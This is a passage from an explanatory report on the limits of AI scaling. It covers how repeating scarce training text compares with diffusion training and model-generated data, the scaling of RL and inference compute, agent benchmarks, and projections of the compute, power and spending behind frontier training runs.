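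The fitted exponents are also imprecise. The exponent for model size in the overfitting term could lie anywhere from 0.61 to 1.70. For 100 trillion tokens, the formula gives a best size of 2.8 trillion parameters, smaller than the 5 trillion that Hoffmann's rule recommends for a single pass. That is hard to believe, and suggests that the fit is unreliable that far beyond its data.

Bryant and Liu also treat text as getting more expensive rather than running out on a particular date. In an example that uses some invented constants, a developer paying web prices does best with about three passes over a large collection. At the price of licensed text, the best plan is 80 passes over a much smaller collection, and at the price of examples written by experts, it is 1,250 passes.

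### Fixed text and unlimited compute

How badly a model overfits depends on how developers train it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million training tokens and unlimited compute. With the standard recipe, adding passes over the data and parameters eventually raised the loss, as Bryant and Liu's law predicts. Kim's group then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation, and found that the best value was about 30 times the usual one. With that value, the loss fell steadily as the model grew, following a power law with a floor.

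Much of the overfitting in such experiments may therefore come from settings that developers chose for plentiful text. Bryant and Liu allow for this by saying that their constants hold for only one training recipe at a time.

Kim and colleagues compared training recipes by the loss each would approach with unlimited compute. An ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged, would reach a lower loss than a single ever larger model. Their best combination of methods reached a loss that the baseline would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but distilling the ensemble into a single model an eighth of its size kept 83% of the benefit.

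No single model trained directly on the text would match the ensemble, however large, because the ensemble's loss has a lower floor. Kim's group expect the saving to persist with more text, but they used only about 1/500,000 as much text as a frontier training run would.

### Diffusion against next-token prediction

Prabhudesai and colleagues found a case in which the training objective determines which method does better. Ordinary next-token prediction is called autoregressive training. A masked diffusion model learns to fill gaps instead. For each passage, the training program picks a random share between 0 and 100%, blanks out about that share of the tokens, and adjusts the model to predict the missing ones from the text on both sides. To write new text, the model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps.

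Diffusion is the worse method when the training text is fresh. Earlier studies found that it could need up to 16 times the compute to reach the same loss. Those studies used each token only once, so they did not show whether diffusion needs more computation or just more examples.

Prabhudesai's group trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models, with between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text, for up to 800 passes. Both kinds used the same transformer design and training settings. The autoregressive models did better around the amount of compute that Hoffmann's rule recommends for that much text. With more passes they stopped improving and began to overfit, while the diffusion models kept improving and overtook them at all three amounts of text. On 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models did best at 50 passes and the diffusion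 models at 500, where the diffusion models still showed no sign of overfitting.

Muennighoff's formula expresses the difference in a single number. R is about 15 for autoregressive training and about 500 for diffusion, which gives these values for repeated text, as multiples of the original:

| Passes | Worth, autoregressive | Worth, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 38.5 |
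| 100 | 16.0 | 90.8 |
| 500 | 16.0 | 317 |

Prabhudesai and colleagues favour the explanation that random gaps turn one passage into many different exercises. An autoregressive model predicts each word from the same words to its left on every pass, while a diffusion model predicts it from a different set of surrounding words each time and so has less chance to memorise the answer. When they gave autoregressive models artificially varied versions of the text, the results supported this explanation.

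The formula also gives a rough estimate of the crossover point. On the least favourable reading of the earlier studies, diffusion needs 16 times as much text to reach the same loss. However often it repeats its text, autoregressive training gains no more than it would from 16 times as much fresh text. To beat it, diffusion would have to gain the equivalent of 256 times as much fresh text, which would take about 360 passes. Prabhudesai's group fitted the threshold directly and found that the compute needed to reach it rises as a power of the number of unique tokens.

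Frontier developers are far from that threshold. Training a model with 5 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens, repeated 360 times, would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 2,000 times as many as training Grok 4 took. That model size is what Hoffmann's rule gives for one pass through the data. Every model in the experiments was larger than the rule recommends, so the true figure is probably higher. Diffusion looks more useful where text or other data is already scarce, as in medicine and robotics.

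In this comparison, Prabhudesai and colleagues set weight decay at the usual 0.1 for every model, which may be far too low for autoregressive training on repeated text. They argue that their settings favour autoregressive models because other researchers had tuned them for that kind, but that tuning did not include the much stronger weight decay that Kim's group needed. Some of diffusion's lead may therefore come from poor tuning of the autoregressive models.

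*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), by Jinjie Ni and colleagues, found that diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones when a limited supply of training text was repeated enough times. The largest experiment trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times. The crossover came later when the text was more plentiful or of higher quality, and earlier when the model was larger. Diffusion's advantage probably doesn't come entirely from discouraging memorisation, because adding noise to autoregressive training, which also discourages it, narrowed the gap without closing it. A rising loss on new text did not always mean worse test results, so loss may exaggerate how much overfitting hurts.

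### Text written by models

Models can also generate training text, and there would be plenty of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is much less clear whether a new model would learn anything from such text.

The best-known objection to training on model-generated text is model collapse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before, and the output became steadily more uniform and less realistic. Rare things disappear first. If a fact takes up one token in a million and the next model trains on a million generated tokens, there is a 37% chance that the fact won't appear in them. If it doesn't, the new model can't learn it or pass it on, so the loss is permanent.

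Collapse depends on discarding the old text. In a simple case, each model in a chain estimates an average from the same number of samples. If each model is trained only on the previous model's output, every step adds the same amount of random error, so the variance after 20 steps is 20 times the variance after the first. If each new batch is added to everything collected so far, the second batch makes up half of the collection, the third makes up a third, and so on. The variance each batch adds is proportional to the square of its share, so the total never exceeds 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 times the variance after the first step.

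Experiments with language models support this. Shumailov's group saw only minor damage when they kept a tenth of the original text in each round, and Villalobos and colleagues cite several other studies in which mixing human and generated text reduced the problem. Since developers have no reason to delete their human text, dramatic collapse is unlikely to limit them.

Avoiding collapse doesn't make generated text as useful as new human text. Villalobos and colleagues also cite results in which repeated training on generated text brought diminishing or negative returns, or made loss fall more slowly with scale. A model's output contains no facts about the world that the model hadn't already learned or been given, so any gain from training on it has to come from something other than new facts.

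When training text runs short, adding variety may help. When the Chinese company Moonshot developed its Kimi K2 model in 2025, it compared ten passes over an original text with a single pass over ten rewritten versions. The score on a test of factual recall was about 24% with the original and 29% with the rewritten versions. Rewriting seems to work for the same reason as random gaps, by presenting familiar material in a new form.

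The other source is a reliable check. A program can test whether generated code runs or a proof is valid and keep only what passes, which adds information the model lacked. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated examples. RL applies the same idea more broadly and needs little human text. *AI in 2030* estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens of training data. It is less clear how far this carries over to subjects such as history or law, where no program can check the answers. Epoch AI also notes that important abilities may not appear in anything a model would produce by itself.

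### A limit on one recipe

If "scaling" means training each larger model on proportionately more new human text, the shortage of text will end it, probably before 2030 if compute keeps growing as it has. But according to *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned, compute could keep growing through 2030 if either generated data or images and video prove worthwhile.

The experiments with scarce text support the claim that other methods eventually do better, but only when a developer has a lot of compute for each token of unique text. Strong weight decay, ensembles and diffusion then outperform autoregressive training in one or a few passes, which works best when there is little compute per token. These alternatives all use more compute than the method they replace, so a shortage of text gives developers another reason to buy chips.

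Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems doing AI research could find an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does, or fewer, so that the size of the text stock would hardly matter. But this assumes that AI research inside a data centre will find the algorithm, and the largest saving measured in the experiments above, Kim's factor of about five, is far smaller than the saving needed to match a person. No published experiment has compared any of these methods on trillions of unique tokens, the amount a frontier developer has.

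## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as further ways to scale

Reinforcement learning (RL) gave developers a way to use more compute without finding more human text. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and other companies soon followed. To make such a model, developers take an ordinary pretrained model and use RL to train it on problems whose answers a program can check. This partly tested the hypothesis that other methods eventually do better than scaling up, because developers turned to RL when they could have kept scaling up pretraining. But they added RL to pretraining, so this did not test whether another method could replace pretraining.

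### How RL on checkable problems works

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure for mathematics problems. Each round has five steps:

1. The program draws 48 problems from the training set.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution.
3. A checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
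4. The program subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts at the same problem. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The checker does not identify the step that made an attempt succeed or fail, so training reinforces everything in a correct attempt, including its wrong turns. Separating the useful steps from the rest takes many repetitions.

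When all 16 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time. RL therefore works best on problems that the model already solves sometimes, which is why developers start from a pretrained model.

Even a useful attempt provides little information, because a right-or-wrong result is worth at most one bit and an attempt can run to over 14,000 tokens. In pretraining, the model would get a correction for its prediction of each of those tokens. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. This helps explain why RL needs so much compute, though one bit about whether a proof works may matter more to users than thousands of bits about word choice.

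### What longer reasoning adds

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can apply little computation to a hard problem if it answers immediately. Writing out intermediate results lets it apply more, because later tokens can draw on those results. The model can also detect a mistake or try another approach. But inference compute grows at least in proportion to the length of the text, and the developer has to supply it again for every question.

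Accuracy often rises by a similar amount each time the reasoning gets ten times longer, until accuracy nears a limit. In a chart that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, from about 20% to about 80%.

RL makes this possible by teaching a model to use a long chain of thought productively. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base model. He measured how much better the reasoning model did with answers of the same length, then how much it gained from longer ones. The gains are in percentage points.

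| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier credited each effect with about half of the improvement. Ord credits inference with larger shares because he includes the benefit of Sonnet 3.7's longer outputs with its reasoning mode off, which were about twice as long as those of its presumed base model.

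The shares are a better guide to how the cost is divided than to what caused the improvement, because the model needed RL to make good use of 30 times as many tokens, and RL would have achieved little without those tokens. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, from when reasoning models had just appeared.

### RL curves with a ceiling

Pretraining has well-established scaling laws, but until late 2025 RL had no comparable ones for language models. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set repeatedly, and measured its success on 1,000 others from the same collection. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

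R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute and R is the average share of attempts that succeed. R0 is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that R approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves.

For their best recipe, ScaleRL, B was about 2 in one set of experiments. With that value, the formula gives the following.

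| RL compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 10 | 99% |

Well above the midpoint, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute, just as excess loss does in pretraining. The main difference is that the exponent is much larger in RL, so ten times the compute removes about 99% of the gap, compared with about 30% of the excess loss in pretraining. With a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, RL improves quickly and then has little left to gain, while pretraining improves slowly over many orders of magnitude of compute. A success rate has to level off at or below 100%, but ScaleRL's fitted ceiling was only 61%.

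The curves predicted longer runs well. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. For comparison, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on an older chip for the RL stage of its R1-Zero model, or only 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain the model.

Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, reached a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, as did using more problems in each round. These last two changes slowed progress at first but led to better results later, so they are real examples of the crossover described earlier.

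Other changes mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. These included how the program averages and normalises rewards, and a schedule that keeps the chips for writing attempts busy alongside the chips for training. The rule for turning advantages into adjustments is harder to classify. Changing it raised the ceiling a lot when Khatri and colleagues tested it alone. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. But when they started from the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, this mainly affected speed and barely moved the ceiling.

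Some of the low ceilings in the separate tests may therefore have come from unstable training that any one of several repairs could fix. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists the adjustment rule among the choices that mostly affect efficiency, and the data, checker quality, context length and architecture among those that can change the ceiling. The evidence is less clear-cut than this division, but the results from the larger model and the longer attempts support it.

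A fitted curve can also suggest a ceiling that isn't there. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-curve, which levels off, and a line that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When the researchers continued to 350 steps, almost doubling the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A developer may therefore be unable to tell from the early part of a run whether a ceiling is near. Any ceiling that does appear applies to one model with one set of problems, and a larger model or new problems may raise it.

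### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

The leading companies use far more RL compute than Khatri's group had, but they publish few curves. Ord worked from two that OpenAI released. In the chart for o1, multiplying RL compute by 100 raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, half the slope of the chart for inference compute. A later chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. Ord concludes that multiplying RL compute by 10,000 raises scores about as much as multiplying inference compute by 100.

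He then compares both with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly one GPT generation, takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching one generation takes a millionfold increase in RL compute.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because it started from almost no compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord thought other companies were close behind, and that perhaps one more tenfold increase would be worth the compute.

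This cost argument is sound whatever the slope of the RL curve. The slope is much less certain, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and the estimate of a millionfold increase comes from multiplying two rough ratios taken from different models and tests.

OpenAI's curve is also much shallower than Khatri's. With B at 2, going from a fifth to four fifths of the possible gain on Khatri's curves takes four times the compute, while going from 20% to 80% on OpenAI's charts takes 10,000 times the compute. The two measurements are not equivalent, because Khatri's is a share of what one small model can gain on problems like those it trained on. OpenAI may also have changed its models and training problems along the way. Its curve could then be made up of many short, steep ones, each with a higher ceiling than the last, but outsiders cannot check this.

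Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's account but calls the RL evidence thin. In Khatri's comparison, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as an older, widely used method, so better algorithms can change the slope. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of the budget, and it has since put much of its effort into applying RL beyond mathematics and coding.

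The reply also addresses the cost of inference. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only roughly threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. This helps developers at the frontier less than people who can wait a year or two, because the hardest tasks of the day need long reasoning from the newest models. The reply acknowledges that this reasoning can be expensive.

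### Where the gains from inference level off

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran the most careful comparison of how far the benefits of more inference compute extend. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), they gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks, and added data from two cybersecurity tests. The next table shows the average gain on the five benchmarks. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the budgets did not all grow by the same factor.

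| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

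The point at which gains stop depends on the task and the model. HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual token budget, while all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first, and later ones generally kept improving. However, that result comes from only 12 problems, and the average gain varied widely between models.

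Part of these gains came from extra guesses. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted the best one. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points with this feedback but only 9 without it. Someone using a model on an unsolved problem usually has no such feedback, so the curves may overstate the benefit of longer reasoning for that person.

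A plateau can also come much earlier. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) defines a plateau as the point where a larger token budget no longer brings a statistically significant improvement. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached that point at 112,000 tokens on search tasks.

Ruiloba Portilla's 2026 post *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* grouped published results by training compute and by the number of tokens used. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Using a tenth of the training compute therefore took about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, slightly less than the 1.4 the post reports.

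The exchange works only up to a point, because scores flattened or fell beyond some number of tokens in every release period. The evidence is observational, and models with more training compute also tend to be newer and use better methods. A fairer comparison in the same post uses two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service tasks.

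### ByteDance's law for agents at work

Developers can also give a model time to learn during a task. The Chinese company ByteDance studied this kind of improvement in *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026), which gave AI agents 134 long tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. The tasks took human experts 57 hours each on average. Each agent worked for 12 hours, tested its own work, and could submit versions to a hidden judge that returned scores or comments. Five models each attempted every task three times. Including further experiments, the study covers roughly 38,000 hours of work.

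Nothing in this process changes the model's parameters. The agent improves because it keeps its files, notes and feedback, so the study concerns inference compute, although it measures hours instead of operations. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed

S(t) = Smax/(1 + (tmid/t)^β)

where t is the time spent, Smax is the ceiling, tmid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets the steepness. This is the same S-curve that Khatri's group used for RL, with a starting score of zero. Claude Opus 4.8, which did best, had 39.0 points out of 100 after 2 hours, 45.7 after 4, 49.8 after 8 and 51.3 after 12. A curve through these scores has a ceiling of about 54 and implies that another 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points.

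Zhu and colleagues explain the shape by treating a task as a network of parts, each worth some of the score. Completed parts help to unlock their neighbours, so progress depends both on how much the agent has finished and on how much remains. If x is the share of the reachable score and each further level of difficulty takes a multiple of the time, then

dx/d(log t) = β·x·(1 − x)

Growth is slow when x is near 0, because there is little to build on, and slow again near 1, because little is left. The S-curve is the solution to this equation.

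The fit is very close, and curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest well. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because a best score so far can never fall and averaging over many tasks smooths out the long plateaus and sudden jumps seen in individual ones. Three other S-curves also fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the theory's curve, while a straight line in the logarithm of time had an error of 0.72. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the ceiling applies to the range they measured and may not be an absolute limit.

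In a control experiment on 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 points, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored only 36.1. Accumulated experience therefore helped more than extra attempts did. This is some evidence against Sutskever's complaint that models cannot learn a job as people do, although the agent loses what it has learned unless somebody saves it, and its scores still level off within a day.

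Newer models also learned faster. On 18 tasks where all models made similarly poor first attempts, models' improvement over two hours grew about eightfold between September 2025 and April 2026. Ord warned during this period that cheap RL scaling was nearly over, and the results show no slowdown. This doesn't refute his warning, because better training problems, larger pretraining runs or improved algorithms could all have contributed.

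### Checkable and open-ended tasks

RL of this kind needs a reliable way to check results, and much valuable work, such as planning a business strategy, has none. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their point supports the version of the ceiling claim in which some abilities lag while most test scores rise.

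The size of the gap depends on whether training on checkable problems also improves other skills. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved coding but not every other skill. So, at least for models of 12 and 14 billion parameters, success on the training subject did not reliably predict results elsewhere.

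The EdgeBench scores offer some support for a gap between work that is easy to score and work that is not. Opus 4.8 scored highest overall and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lowest. Opus led DeepSeek by 41 points in formal mathematics, where a program checks every proof, and by 24 in software, but by only 10 in professional knowledge work, where graders follow a written list of criteria. But scores in different fields are not strictly comparable, and even the knowledge work tasks came with detailed feedback. In McFadyen's experiments, longer reasoning barely changed scores on HealthBench, which also uses written criteria, but the judge was a small, old model that may have missed improvements. Truly open-ended work is hard to score at all, which causes the gap and also makes it difficult to measure.

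### Another thing to scale

Whether RL replaced scale depends on what happens when both pretraining and RL grow. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess, because training many language models at both stages would cost too much. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

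The loss after pretraining predicted the success rate after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. The best share of compute for RL grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A fitted law put the best share at about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million, so pretraining still received most of the compute. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, showed the same links between pretraining and RL.

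These models are much smaller than frontier models, so they are a poor basis for estimating a frontier model's budget. But the direction of their results agrees with Khatri's finding that a larger model has a higher RL ceiling. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that the best model size for RL follows a power law in training compute.

RL may also depend on pretraining for the range of solutions it can find. In the chess experiments, RL improved the model's first answer much more reliably than it raised the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right. More pretraining often raised that chance more than RL did. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it raised the probability of some correct moves that had been very unlikely, but also reinforced wrong ones.

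Cheng and colleagues found a similar mixture in language models. After RL, a model used an average of 2.7 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.2, although 13% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. In mathematics, it often solved more problems than the original on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, both rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. So RL can do more than reinforce what a model already does, but it doesn't always increase the range of problems the model can solve.

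The shift to reasoning models therefore supports a limited version of the hypothesis that other methods do better once models reach a certain scale. Around 2025, adding compute to RL or longer reasoning improved models more than adding the same amount to pretraining alone, largely because developers had used so little compute on them. This advantage shrinks as the compute used for RL approaches the amount used for pretraining. Larger pretraining runs may then become worthwhile again, because a better pretrained model gains more from both RL and longer reasoning.

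## How far chips, power and money let models grow

Pretraining, RL and long reasoning all run on the same chips, so a shortage of chips, electricity or money would slow all three, even if every scaling law kept holding. Under the law used earlier, in which excess loss falls with an exponent of 0.155, cutting excess loss by a given percentage always takes the same multiple of compute. Steady progress with one recipe therefore requires compute to keep multiplying.

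| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly fall in excess loss | Years to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 22% | 2.8 |
| 4-fold | 19% | 3.2 |
| 2.5-fold | 13% | 4.9 |
| 1.3-fold | 4% | 17 |

Models go on improving in every row, so this limit is a shortage and not a ceiling.

### How fast compute is growing

Training compute for frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Companies have disclosed little about their largest training runs since early 2025, so spending is now the better indicator. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

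Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant.

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 came second with 946 megawatts. Such estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, so Colossus 2 may be the larger of the two.

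### Room to take a larger share

Frontier companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply for a while because they use only part of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommender systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics. The figures for Google's and Meta's frontier divisions are close to guesses, although Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

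In Epoch AI's illustration, the two leading companies together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they would reach 80% in about three years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the total. For the companies' compute to keep quadrupling each year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

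A company can also give its largest training run a larger share of its existing compute. But its customers need the same chips, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Better hardware eases this competition for chips a little. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

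### A forecast for 2030, two years on

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* forecast that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, an increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The forecast covers what suppliers could support, but not whether anyone would pay for it. It estimates the largest run each of four constraints would allow.

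| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread over many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The electricity estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times larger than Llama's. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

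Latency is a delay that extra chips cannot remove. Training has to finish one batch of text before it starts the next, and within each batch the signals pass through the model's layers in order. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond some size, making them larger barely reduces the number of steps. Epoch AI's separate study of data movement estimates that latency limits training runs to 2 × 10³¹ operations, and that moving data between chips already becomes a problem above 2 × 10²⁸.

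The forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI assumed that training compute would grow fourfold a year from about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, which implies about 2 × 10²⁶ by mid-2025. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. From there, threefold annual growth would be enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, and 2.5-fold growth would reach about 8 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI also expected production of AI chips to rise by 30% to 100% a year and each new chip to be 44% faster, which together imply that computing power would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. It has actually grown 2.5-fold a year, in the upper half of that range. Single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 also look realistic, since the largest under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

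This growth looks harder to sustain in the remaining years. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Its list of planned sites implies that the record will rise from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, which is only about 2.2-fold a year, though companies may yet announce larger sites. Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expect a slowdown because the delay between planning new capacity and using it is growing. For example, the most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build.

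### How large the models could become

Available power allows a rough projection of model size. The Colossus 2 site has 946 megawatts of power and the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A site like that performs about 7 × 10²⁷ operations in three months if it runs at 40% of its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

Suppose the largest pretraining run for a 2026 model used 200,000 H100s, the largest for a 2028 model will use 3 gigawatts of chips like those in Colossus 2, and the largest for a 2031 model will use 11 gigawatts of chips 2.7 times as efficient. Suppose also that developers have 200 trillion tokens of distinct text, images and other data, and build mixture-of-experts models. The 2026 model uses an eighth of its parameters for each token and trains best on 120 tokens per active parameter. The later models use a thirtieth of their parameters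 and train best on 240 tokens per active parameter.

| Model year | Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.8 |
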